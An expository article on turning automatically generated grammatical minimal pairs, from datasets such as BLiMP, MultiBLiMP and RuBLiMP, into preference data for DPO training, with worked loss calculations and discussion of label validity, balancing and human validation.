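# Automatically generated minimal pairs as preference data for language models

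## What a minimal pair is and how preference learning uses one

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in only one controlled respect. In "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", only the verb ending differs, and it makes the second sentence ungrammatical. Preference learning, a common way of adjusting a language model after its initial training, uses pairs of texts in which the better one is marked. Normally a person or a second language model has to read both texts and mark the better one. A computer program can generate minimal pairs in large numbers and record which text is better, because it put the error in the other one on purpose. The pairs are therefore a possible source of training data that needs no separate labeling.

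### Minimal pairs and acceptability

The term "minimal pair" comes from phonology, the study of the sound systems of languages. "Pat" and "bat" differ in a single sound and mean different things, so p and b must be separate sounds in English. Linguists who study sentences similarly change one feature, hold everything else fixed, and see whether native speakers' judgement changes. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to language models with pairs such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The researcher checks whether a finished model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, and no training takes place. The comparison is fair only if the two sentences match in properties such as length and word choice, which is called syntactic control. Otherwise, extra length or rare words could lower a sentence's probability regardless of its grammar.

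"Better" can mean more grammatical or more acceptable. A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language, and acceptable to the degree that native speakers judge it natural. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but strikes people as odd, while many listeners accept "the world in which we live in", which has one preposition too many. A generator works from rules, so its labels are claims about grammaticality. Human checks measure acceptability, often only in relative terms. The raters for *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian test set, had to pick one sentence of each pair. Their choices show which sentence they preferred but not how acceptable either one is, since people can clearly prefer one of two bad sentences.

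Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formal account of why the two sentences need to match. They treat a sentence $s$ as the product of two hidden things: a message $m$ that the speaker wants to convey, and a variable $g$, which is 1 if the speaker puts the message into words grammatically and 0 if an error slips in. Then

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m).$$

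A sentence with a rare message is improbable even if its grammar is perfect. If two sentences convey the same message, the message's probability, $P(m)$, is the same for both, and the remaining difference in their probabilities comes from the error. So under this definition, a minimal pair is a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differs from it by one error and is very probably an attempt at the same message.

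Hu and colleagues' toy example combines "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of the eight resulting strings are grammatical. Pairing each grammatical string with each ungrammatical one gives fifteen pairs, seven of which differ by a single edit. Even a single edit can change the message. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", probably because people write about one moon far more often than about several. Using 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs, they also confirmed their account's prediction that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are not compared within their pairs. A model's probabilities reveal grammar mostly through comparisons within pairs, and preference learning takes comparisons as input.

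### Preference learning and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, the chosen one $y_w$ (w for winner) and the rejected one $y_l$ (l for loser). In the classic procedure, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before replacing part of it, a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. To turn these picks into something a program can optimise, researchers assume that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model:

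$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. It is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, about 0.73 when the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, and about 0.88 when it is higher by 2. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

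Nobody can observe the rewards, so the classic procedure trains a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs. This loss falls as the chosen response's estimated reward increases relative to the rejected one's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high estimated rewards, with a penalty for diverging from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. A positive number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

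Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the reinforcement learning problem. The best possible model $\pi^*$ is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with each response reweighted by its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

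$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses and hopelessly expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses to one prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference of the two rewards, so $Z(x)$ drops out. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training:

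$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The loss for a single pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big).$$

$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The margin is $\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]$, the quantity inside the round brackets. Training lowers the average of $\mathcal{L}$ over the dataset.

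For example, let the chosen text be "The dogs bark at night", the rejected text "The dogs barks at night", and $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, the model and its reference are identical. Suppose both give the chosen sentence a log-probability of −20 (about two in a billion) and the rejected one −21. Both values of $\Delta$ are then 0, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. The model already ranks the two sentences correctly, but this doesn't lower the loss, because DPO measures change from the reference.

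Now let an update raise the chosen sentence to −19 and lower the rejected one to −24. (A real update would be smaller.) The margin becomes

$$0.1 \times \big[(-19 + 20) - (-24 + 21)\big] = 0.1 \times \big[1 - (-3)\big] = 0.4,$$

and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.4) \approx 0.513$. The pair also pulls less hard from now on. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's push on the weights is proportional to $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which was 0.5 at the start and is now about 0.40. With $\beta = 0.5$ the same changes would have produced a margin of 2 and a loss of about 0.127, leaving little reason to move further. This fits the description by Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on post-training, of what the parameter does: a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its reference, a small one lets it wander.

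Three quarters of the margin in this example came from the bad sentence becoming less likely. The loss would have been the same 0.513 if the good sentence had dropped to −21 and the bad one to −26. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that losses of this type constrain only the gap between the two. A fall in the probability of the preferred text is called likelihood displacement.

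The formula does not depend on who or what judged $y_w$ to be better. Lambert points out that DPO works with feedback from other models as well as from people, and that most current uses rely on labels from a strong model. He regards DPO as a way to get a solid model rather than the best one. He lists Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the models trained with DPO or a mixture that includes it.

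### Fitting a bare sentence pair into the format

A linguist's minimal pair has no prompt, but DPO uses one. The simplest solution is to leave the prompt empty and use the two whole sentences as responses. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, has this layout, with "The sky is blue." as chosen and "The sky is green." as rejected. In a later version, the shared beginning "The sky is" becomes the prompt, and "blue." and "green." are the responses. The library can also make this split automatically, using a function in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* that takes the longest common prefix of the two texts as the prompt. For agreement pairs, it is cleaner to cut before the verb, because the longest common prefix of "The dogs bark." and "The dogs barks.", compared letter by letter, is "The dogs bark", which leaves only a full stop and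 "s." as the responses.

The other option is to write an instruction that both sentences answer equally well, such as "Write a sentence about dogs." This looks more like ordinary chat data, but the model learns to favour "bark" after that particular request, and we would need to measure whether the preference carries over to other text. Asking the model which sentence is grammatical would train a different skill because, as Hu and colleagues note, the model must understand the word "grammatical" as well as the grammar itself.

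Between the empty prompt and the shared prefix, the choice makes no difference to the loss. A language model computes the probability of a text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), each time given everything before it, so the log-probability of a response is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Suppose the −20 of the good sentence consists of −9 for "The dogs", −5 for "bark" and −6 for "at night", and the −21 of the bad one consists of −9, −5.5 and −6.5. The −9 is the same in both sums because the same words follow the same context. It stays equal however training changes the weights, so it cancels in the loss and in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. It therefore does not matter whether "The dogs" sits in the prompt or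 in the responses, provided the text splits into the same tokens either way. The words "at night" are identical too, but they follow "bark" in one sentence and "barks" in the other. Their probabilities differ, and nothing cancels.

Sometimes the error appears only in the shared words after the difference. Warstadt and colleagues have pairs that change the noun ("that chair" against "that chairs") and others that change the word before it ("that chair" against "those chair"). In "Rachelle had bought those chair", nothing is wrong until "chair", which is also the last word of the good sentence. Shared words after the difference are more of a problem in longer texts. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) train models to extract structured records from text, and many of their rejected outputs are the correct record with one label swapped for a plausible wrong one. These near-minimal pairs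 were made for training. Fodeh and colleagues argue that ordinary DPO spreads its updates over brackets and field names instead of concentrating them on the few tokens that decide whether the record is right, a problem they call gradient dilution.

### When a pair is valid

A pair's intended contrast is the single difference meant to separate its two sides, together with the claim about which side is better. A valid pair must meet three conditions.

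The chosen sentence in a minimal pair must actually be better than the rejected one. Suppose a program lists "sheep" as a plural noun and generates "The sheep graze here" as chosen and "The sheep grazes here" as rejected. Both sentences are fine English, because "sheep" can also be singular, so the label marks a difference in quality that does not exist. Dialects cause a similar problem, and Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that some of their contrasts do not hold in every variety of English.

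The contrast also has to be the only relevant difference between the two sentences. Hu and colleagues give the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself" beside "He went to the store herself". The second sentence has the grammatical error, but it also replaces an uncommon name with a very common pronoun, which is an off-target change. In a test, this can make a competent model look incompetent, because "He went to the store" is much more probable than "Cordelia went to the store". DPO corrects for this difference by measuring each sentence's probability relative to a reference model, but the model being trained can still lower its loss by making "Cordelia" more likely and "He" less likely at the start of a sentence, without learning anything about "herself".

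Finally, the preference label must mark the better sentence as chosen. Marking the worse one is a simple form of label noise. For example, given "The label on the bottles is torn" and "The label on the bottles are torn", a program that mistakes "bottles" for the subject will mark the second sentence as chosen. The first sentence is still better and only the verb differs, but training on the pair teaches the model the agreement error.

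### A cheap label and an open question

Generated pairs are attractive partly because a template or a parser (a program that assigns a grammatical structure to a sentence) can label a million of them about as easily as a hundred. *SAGA* (2026), a project on Nordic languages, relies on the existence of parsers for many languages in which nobody has collected preference data. The signal should also be clearer, because the sentences in a valid minimal pair differ in only one way. When two free answers differ in length, tone and content, a label saying that one is better does not show which difference made it better. The chosen sentence does not have to be good writing, since a model can learn from a difference in quality during preference tuning even when both responses are weak.

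All of this depends on each pair differing in the way it is meant to. One critique, *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), objects that BLiMP's templates often yield implausible sentences with little variety in structure. Warstadt and colleagues reply that both members of a pair are equally implausible, so the grammatical contrast still explains any difference in probability. That works for a test but is less reassuring for training, where a model that sees a thousand pairs from the same template may learn something about the template rather than the rule. A faulty rule can also spoil every pair it produces, whereas a careless human labeller spoils one pair at a time. Warstadt and colleagues dropped two whole sets of pairs after too many human judges disagreed with the labels, and would not have found the problem without that human check.

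## Pairs built from grammar templates: BLiMP

BLiMP, by Warstadt and colleagues, is an English test set of 67,000 minimal pairs that a program assembled from grammar templates. The same kind of program could also produce preference data for grammar.

### From template to sentence pair

The pairs fall into 67 paradigms of 1,000 pairs each. All pairs in a paradigm illustrate one contrast, such as a plural subject followed by a singular verb, and related paradigms form twelve larger groups, such as subject-verb agreement. Each paradigm has a template, written by a linguist, that fixes the order of the phrases in the good and the bad sentence. A script fills the template from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, compared with under 200 in earlier generated test sets. Each item has notes on its form (singular or plural, for instance), the phrases it combines with, and its meaning.

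Take the pair "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". Slightly simplified, the script could build it like this:

1. The template asks for a determiner, a plural noun, a present-tense verb and a name, in that order. It also defines the error: the bad sentence gets the singular form of the verb.
2. The script draws the verb "disgust". According to the vocabulary, this verb needs an object, and the object must be able to feel disgust.
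3. It draws a plural noun that can be the subject of "disgust". "Casseroles" will do. If the verb had been "insult", the script would have had to find a person.
4. It draws a determiner that agrees with a plural noun, which allows "these" and excludes "this".
5. It draws a suitable object, "Kayla".
6. It writes the sentence out twice, once with "disgust" and once with "disgusts", and records the first version as acceptable.

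Step 1 determines the label, before the script draws any words. Steps 2 to 5 keep the rest of the sentence grammatical and reasonably sensible.

Some templates are less specific. The word "ever" normally needs a negation, a question or something similar nearby, so "The truck has ever tipped over" is ungrammatical, while "The truck has clearly tipped over" is fine. The template for this contrast accepts any verb phrase. The script picks any verb, adds the objects or clauses it requires, and puts the same phrase into both sentences.

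### Controls within a pair

The two sentences of a BLiMP pair differ in at most one vocabulary item, or contain the same words in a different order, as in "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?" They also have the same number of vocabulary items. "Drop by" counts as one item, as "visit" does, so the sentences in a few pairs differ in length by a word, but the longer sentence is about as likely to be the good one as the bad one.

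Even when two sentences differ in only one word, one version of that word may be more common than the other. A model might prefer "that chair" to "that chairs" simply because it has seen "chair" more often. BLiMP helps with this by covering many contrasts from both sides. For example, some pairs change the determiner instead of the noun, so a general preference for "chair" doesn't help the model choose between the two sentences.

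Distractor nouns guard against a different mistake. In "The sisters of Cheryl bake", the noun next to the verb is singular, so a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will choose "bakes". The neural models that Warstadt and colleagues tested all scored above chance on such pairs, but lower than on pairs without a distractor.

Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024), in *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, applied BLiMP's method to Basque, Hindi and Swahili, with about 300 words per language, and made this control stricter. A Basque verb agrees with its object as well as its subject. If both are plural, a model can pick the right verb form based on the wrong noun. Their script therefore always gives the noun under test a different number from the other nouns in the sentence. In Swahili, where nouns belong to one of 18 classes and the verb must match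 the subject's class, the distractor always comes from a different class than the subject.

### Balance across the dataset

A model can learn the wrong thing from a dataset even if every pair in it is well controlled. The six pairs below are invented. Each of the last three columns shows whether a simple rule that doesn't check agreement would pick the chosen sentence.

| Chosen / rejected verb | Reject verbs without -s | Prefer an odd number of words in -s | Match the nearest noun |
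|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barks / bark | right | right | right |
| The man sings / sing | right | right | right |
| The dog near the cars barks / bark | right | wrong | wrong |
| The dogs bark / barks | wrong | right | right |
| The men sing / sings | wrong | wrong | right |
| The dogs near the car bark / barks | wrong | right | wrong |

If the dataset contained only the first three pairs, which all have singular subjects, the rule "reject verbs without -s" would always be right. A model could then lower its loss by making verbs ending in -s more likely everywhere, and it would write "The dogs barks". With the three plural-subject pairs included, the rule is right in only three of six cases, which is no better than guessing.

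Suppose DPO training with $\beta = 0.1$ has raised the log-probability of every verb in -s by 1 and lowered that of every verb without -s by 1. A singular pair then has a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.598, while a plural pair has a margin of −0.2 and a loss of 0.798. The average loss over the balanced dataset is 0.698, slightly worse than the 0.693 at which training starts. Learning agreement lowers the loss on all six pairs, so training now favours it over the shortcut.

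Balancing singular and plural does not remove every shortcut. A rule that prefers sentences with an odd number of words ending in -s gets both "The dog barks" and "The dogs bark" right. It fails only on sentences with irregular plurals such as "men" or an additional noun. A rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun fails only when there is a distractor. Dataset builders must think of a shortcut before they can include pairs that defeat it. MultiBLiMP, a later multilingual test set, has its own balancing step.

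BLiMP has paradigms in which "that" is right and "who" is wrong ("Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad") and an equal number in which "who" is right and "that" is wrong ("Nina has learned who most men sound like"). Warstadt and colleagues report that their models did well on the first kind and badly on the second. Without the second kind, the results would have suggested that the models had learned how question words work.

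In Hindi, the subject takes the marker "ne" if the sentence has an object and the verb presents the action as completed. Kryvosheieva and Levy wrote three test suites with "ne", where the completed form of the verb is correct, and three without it, where the habitual form is correct. Multilingual BERT, an early Google model, favored the habitual form with or without "ne". Its accuracy was therefore significantly below chance on the suites with "ne", although it looked respectable on the others.

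### The two-by-two design

For some contrasts, such as parasitic gaps, the two sentences in a pair cannot contain the same words, because one has a phrase that the other lacks. In "The investigators know who the story about is likely to damage severely", the word "who" stands for both the missing object of "damage" and the missing noun after "about". Linguists call these empty places gaps. The gap after "about" is parasitic because it is acceptable only if there is also a gap after "damage". Filling the gap after "damage" with "the campaign" makes the sentence ungrammatical.

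To see whether a model has learned this, a researcher can compare how strongly it expects "severely" and "the campaign" after "damage". But one of them may be far more common than the other, whatever the grammar requires. The two-by-two design adds a second context, in which the grammar requires the opposite choice:

| After "The investigators know" | Second gap left open | Second gap filled |
|---|---|---|
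| who the story about... | is likely to damage severely (good) | is likely to damage the campaign severely (bad) |
| that the story about the politician... | is likely to damage severely (bad) | is likely to damage the campaign severely (good) |

Researchers usually measure expectation as surprisal, $S = -\log_2 P$, where $P$ is the probability of a word given the words before it. One more bit of surprisal means half the probability. For each row, let

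$$\Delta = S(\text{filled}) - S(\text{open}),$$

taken at the point where the two versions part. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model prefers the open gap. The direct comparison asks whether $\Delta_{\text{who}} > 0$. The difference of differences asks whether $\Delta_{\text{who}} - \Delta_{\text{that}} > 0$, that is, whether "who" makes the open gap more attractive than it was with "that".

*Exploring Gaps in the APS* (Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock, 2025) shows how much the choice of words can matter, using an item from an earlier test by Lan and colleagues. In that item, "you" fills the gap and "soon" follows the gap when it is left open. After "who", GPT-2 gave "you" a surprisal of 4.14 bits and "soon" 22.98, so $\Delta_{\text{who}} = -18.84$. After "that", the values were 5.77 and 23.34, so $\Delta_{\text{that}} = -17.57$. Subtracting $\Delta_{\text{that}}$ from $\Delta_{\text{who}}$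 gives −1.27. GPT-2 still gets the item wrong, but nearly all of the failure suggested by $\Delta_{\text{who}}$ alone came from "soon" being much less expected than "you", even after "that".

To make a cleaner set, Pistotti and colleagues then had Google's Gemini 2.5 write 40 items, which they checked by hand. They dropped seven whose main verb made some versions ungrammatical for unrelated reasons ("believed", for instance, does not go with a clause beginning with "who"). On the remaining 33, GPT-2 scored 51.5% on the direct comparison, about chance, and 87.9% on the difference of differences. It therefore got at least twelve items right on the second measure but wrong on the first.

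The direct comparison keeps everything before the critical word identical, so the result can reflect the model's general preference for one word over the other, but not a difference in context. The difference of differences subtracts that preference, but it compares contexts that differ in two respects, since the "that" row also fills the first gap with "the politician". A model can also pass this second test while assigning a lower probability to the good sentence than to the bad one, as long as the difference is smaller with "who" than with "that".

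For these reasons Pistotti and colleagues favour a third comparison, which keeps the words at the gap identical and changes only "who" to "that". GPT-2 behaved as expected in all four arrangements of open and filled gaps. It also scored higher on the two older measures with their items than with the sentences by Lan and colleagues, where it had scored 5.6% and 68.8%, so those sentences probably caused part of the earlier failure. Because the study used only 33 items and one old model, it is evidence about measurement more than about what language models have learned.

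All of these sentences served as tests. As preference data, they would form two pairs, one for each row of the table, with the good sentence as chosen. If training only makes "severely" more likely everywhere, the margin of the "who" pair grows and the margin of the "that" pair shrinks by about the same amount. The two-by-two design therefore balances out this effect within a single item, just as including both singular and plural subjects does across a dataset.

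### Human validation

Warstadt and colleagues checked their labels on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They took five pairs from each paradigm and showed each pair to 20 self-described native speakers in the United States, who chose the more acceptable sentence. A paradigm stayed in BLiMP if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs. Two paradigms failed and 67 passed. Among those 67, the majority agreed with 96.4% of the labels, and individual raters agreed 88.6% of the time.

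The 96.4% figure comes from 335 of the 67,000 pairs, all from paradigms that had already passed the threshold. Five pairs per paradigm are enough to expose a template that is always wrong, but they are a weak check on one that is occasionally wrong. If one label in ten were wrong and the raters caught every error, the paradigm would still pass about 92% of the time. A hundred wrong labels in a thousand would do limited damage to a benchmark average but would add noticeable noise to training data.

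Majority votes also hide disagreement. In one paradigm the good sentence is "Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed" and the bad one is "Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain". Individual raters agreed with the label only 61% of the time, but the paradigm still passed the majority vote. Training on it would push a model towards a distinction that many speakers barely perceive.

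Raters can agree on a label that depends on more than grammar. Individual raters agreed with 96% of the labels in a paradigm that treats "Katherine can't help himself" as an error, but that label assumes Katherine is a woman. A model needs only a loose association between names and genders to pass this test, and training on the same pairs would strengthen that association as if it were a rule of grammar.

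Kryvosheieva and Levy reused BLiMP's threshold, with ten native speakers per language and five pairs per test suite. They counted only speakers who also got two control pairs right, in which the bad sentence contained a nonsensical word form. All eight Basque and all six Hindi suites passed, but two of the eight Swahili suites failed. Both teams had to discard templates despite their experience. Raters in both studies only chose the better sentence in each pair, which confirms that the intended sentence is better but not that the intended contrast is the only difference.

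### Criticism of template data

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* gives the most detailed criticism, which is that BLiMP's sentence structures vary little. In four of BLiMP's six paradigms for subject-verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb. The other two have distractors, but the subject is always the first noun, so the rule "agree with the first noun" works in all six. That rule would fail on a sentence such as "Behind the dogs the cat sleeps."

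The critics wrote a simple rule for each paradigm, based on features such as the presence of a particular word or the length of the sentence. These rules picked the right sentence 84.35% of the time on average and were perfect in 14 paradigms. This shows how accurate a learner could be without grammar. It doesn't measure how often language models use such rules, since the critics wrote them while looking at the paradigms and do not claim that models follow them. In two of the paradigms about "ever", for example, the word occurs only in the bad sentences. As preference data, those 2,000 pairs would reward a model for never writing "ever".

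The other complaint is that the sentences are often odd. Warstadt and colleagues themselves give the example "Sam ran around some glaciers", but reply that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. The formal account by Hu and colleagues supports this reply. The critics answer that implausibility might interact with the grammatical contrast. They cite Sprouse and colleagues, who found that implausibility may affect people's judgements even when they choose between two sentences.

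One alternative is to write the sentences by hand. The critics recommend a collection based on a linguistics journal and a textbook, with 519 sentence types and eight plausible sentences for each. It yields 2,391 minimal pairs, which is plenty for a test but rather few for training. Another alternative is to have people review the generated pairs. *BLiMP-IT* (Barbini, Piccini Bianchessi and colleagues) describes an Italian generator that favours words it has used less often and filters out pairs with a repeated structure. At least two experts still read each pair, and some stiff or implausible sentences were found only then. The project had produced 2,899 pairs, and reviewing them took much of the labour that generated labels are meant to save.

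The reply about equal implausibility answers the original complaint fairly well when the pairs are used as training data. The casserole pair does not teach a model that casseroles are a likely topic, because the words before the verb cancel in the DPO loss. Odd words after the verb could still have an effect, and whether agreement learned from strange sentences carries over to ordinary ones still needs to be measured.

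Monotony is a bigger problem that the reply doesn't address. A shortcut can inflate a test score only if the model already follows it, but training can teach the model a new one. Training strengthens whatever separates the chosen sentences from the rejected ones, and two equally implausible sentences can still differ in the word "ever". Mixing many paradigms helps when their shortcuts conflict, as with "who" and "that". But if the templates are uniform enough for a model to tell them apart, it could learn a separate shortcut for each. High scores on fresh pairs from the same template would not reveal this. A better check would be to train on pairs that change the noun ("that chair" against "that chairs") and test on pairs that change the determiner.

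## Pairs built from parsed text: MultiBLiMP, RuBLiMP and LIT

One way to avoid the repetitiveness of templates is to take sentences people have already written and put a single error into each. *RuBLiMP* (Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues, 2024) compares its Russian test set, which draws on Wikipedia, news articles and books, with the Russian part of CLAMS, an older set built from templates. The roughly 40,000 CLAMS pairs contain 126 different words and 70 sentence structures. RuBLiMP's 28,000 pairs about syntax contain 57,900 different words and 15,900 structures.

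A template specifies which noun is the subject, but a program that edits existing sentences needs a parse to find it. MultiBLiMP, RuBLiMP and UrBLiMP, a smaller Urdu set, served as tests, while LIT, an English system, supplied training data for classifiers. None of the four projects used its pairs for preference learning.

### Finding an edit and checking it

A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on. In "The boys near the gate walk home", it links "boys" to "walk" as its subject, and "gate" to "boys". A program can use these links to identify "boys" as the reason "walk" is plural, although "gate" is closer. The program parses only this human-written sentence. It then changes "walk" to "walks" and uses the original as the chosen sentence and the edited version as the rejected one.

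Keeping the human sentence as the chosen one also protects the preference label from parsing errors. Even if the parser mistakes "bottles" for the subject of "The label on the bottles is torn", the chosen sentence keeps the writer's verb form, which is usually correct.

A parser can also check whether the edited sentence really contains the error. *Evaluating the Morphosyntactic Well-formedness of Generated Texts* (Pratapa, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in a score called L'AMBRE. The program parses a text and tests every agreement, case and verb-form rule that applies to it. A German sentence that breaks two of seven applicable rules scores 5/7, or 0.71. L'AMBRE is designed to grade machine translation and other generated text, so it produces no pairs.

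A parser only needs to handle correct sentences well to find an edit, and most parsers learn from correct sentences. Checking the edit is harder because the parser must also describe a faulty sentence accurately.

### MultiBLiMP's four stages

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler et al., 2025) combines two resources that many annotators built over many years. Universal Dependencies is a collection of 296 treebanks (texts with a parse for every sentence) in 168 languages. UniMorph is a set of dictionaries that list word forms with their grammatical features. The invented sentence about the boys can illustrate each stage.

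In the extraction stage, the program collects sentences in which a noun is the subject of a verb. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the verb or one of its auxiliaries must be finite, as "walk" is and "to walk" is not. Several filters then remove risky sentences:

- The program skips sentences that the annotators marked for a typo, a foreign word, unusual style or a speaker's self-correction.
- It drops subjects that contain a conjunction, because the nouns in "the boy and the girls" have conflicting numbers.
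- It drops verbs with a placeholder subject, as in "It surprised the boys that he left", and some related constructions with clauses as subjects.

Jumelet and colleagues also left out whole treebanks, mostly of speech or historical texts, and one German treebank because of its annotation quality. "The boys near the gate walk home" passes all of these filters.

The validation stage tests whether the language really has the agreement in question. For each feature value $x$, such as "plural", the program counts how often the verb has the same value as its subject:

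$$P(\text{verb is } x \mid \text{subject is } x,\ \text{word order}).$$

For plural subjects that come before the verb, the result is 0.989 in Dutch and 0.161 in Turkish. A Turkish verb may take a plural ending after a plural subject but usually doesn't. "Oğlanlar yürüyorlar" and "Oğlanlar yürüyor" are both correct and both mean "the boys are walking". A program that flipped the number of the verb would label one of these correct sentences as bad, in this case the more common one.

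A statistical test then classifies the true share as above 0.9, below 0.9 or uncertain. The program discards a condition only if the share is significantly below 0.9, so uncertain conditions stay in the dataset. For small treebanks, the result is often uncertain. Even if every subject in a sample agreed with its verb, a condition would need 22 examples to pass as above 0.9, since $0.9^{22} \approx 0.098$ is the first power of 0.9 below the significance level of 0.1. Jumelet and colleagues also correct for running many tests, which raises the number further. In 14 of the 101 languages, no condition passed the test.

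This stage keeps Turkish pairs with singular subjects, where agreement is strict, and removes those with plural subjects. The chosen verb in the remaining number pairs is always singular, so a model could learn to reject plural verbs, just as it could learn to reject verbs without -s in English. Balancing can't remove this shortcut because there are no pairs in which the chosen verb is plural. Training on these pairs would therefore push the model away from a plural ending that Turkish allows.

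Counting separately by word order helps with languages such as Dutch, where "jij doet" ("you do") becomes "doe jij" when the verb comes first. The program misses some finer conditions. For example, it does not separate French participles after the auxiliary "être", which agree with the subject, from those after "avoir", which do not. One of the published sample pairs, in Spanish, contrasts "ha colaborado" ("has collaborated") with "ha colaborados" as a case of agreement between subject and participle. The second form is wrong, as labeled, but the error is not one of subject agreement, because a Spanish participle never changes after this auxiliary.

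The program then looks up "walk" with the features from the tree, identifies it as a present-tense plural, and searches for forms of the same verb with a different number. It finds "walks" and writes "The boys near the gate walks home". One sentence can yield several pairs, since "He is" can become "He are" or "He am". Where UniMorph has no dictionary for a language, the program builds one from the treebanks and discards rare entries that conflict with common ones, as these are probably annotation errors.

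The balancing stage keeps at most 100 pairs per condition and favors unusual ones. It looks at the subject's form, the verb's form, the distance between them, and whether the nouns in between match the subject's features. If $P(x_i)$ is the frequency of one of these properties, the probability of drawing a pair is

$$Q(x) = \frac{P(x)^{-1}}{\sum_{x'} P(x')^{-1}}, \qquad P(x) = \prod_i P(x_i),$$

where the sum runs over all candidate pairs. "Gate" is a distractor noun. If only 5% of candidates had such a noun, our sentence would be 19 times as likely to be drawn as one that lacked it but was otherwise comparable. Matching the verb to the nearest noun therefore works less often than it would in ordinary text.

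This procedure reduced 1.4 million pairs to 128,321. The number per language ranges from seven in Gujarati to 8,832 in Russian, with 770 in English. The pairs cover only agreement in number, person and gender. Indo-European languages dominate, partly because they have more treebanks.

Jumelet and colleagues considered a full human check too expensive for so many languages. They made spot checks and corrected individual languages after feedback from experts, so there is no overall figure for how many pairs are valid. Model scores offer some indirect evidence. The open model OLMo2 32B matched 99.5% of the English labels, which would be unlikely if many of them were wrong. For Tupinambá, an indigenous language of Brazil, most of the large models got at most one of nine pairs right, which could mean either that the models haven't learned the language or that the labels are faulty.

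Models also made more mistakes when the correct verb form split into more tokens than the wrong one. The sentences in each pair have the same number of words, but the program does not control how many tokens they have. DPO scores each sentence relative to a reference model, which cancels the longer form's initial disadvantage, but training still has more tokens to adjust in that form.

Such pairs may be useful for training. After accounting for model size and family, Jumelet and colleagues found that models scored 3.29 percentage points lower after post-training, which usually includes preference learning.

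### Expert rules for Russian and Urdu

MultiBLiMP applies one procedure to every language, while RuBLiMP covers only Russian but in more depth, with 45 sets of 1,000 pairs on phenomena including verb prefixes and tense. A parser analyses sentences of 6 to 50 tokens, and a program then edits them using rules written by three Russian-speaking computational linguists. These rules add, replace, swap or move material. For example, one sentence is "Vpervye kosmonavt spal v nevesomosti" ("For the first time an astronaut slept in zero gravity"). The program finds the noun after the preposition "v" ("in") and puts it into a case that this preposition does not allow, which gives "v nevesomost'yu".

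An automatic parser makes more mistakes than a good treebank, so Taktasheva and colleagues compare its output with a morphological lexicon, a dictionary that lists the possible grammatical features of each word form. For agreement pairs, the program applies several checks:

1. Before the edit, the subject and the verb must agree according to the lexicon as well. If they don't, the parser has probably linked the wrong words.
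2. The program never changes a subject that also controls the form of another word, such as an adjective. That would create two errors instead of one.
3. The new form must be unambiguous. In Russian, the same noun form often serves as both a singular object and a plural subject.
4. The program leaves the verb's gender alone if the subject is a proper noun or a job title, because these can take either gender.

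A last filter removes sentences that language models have probably seen in training. This keeps the test fair but doesn't affect whether the pairs are valid.

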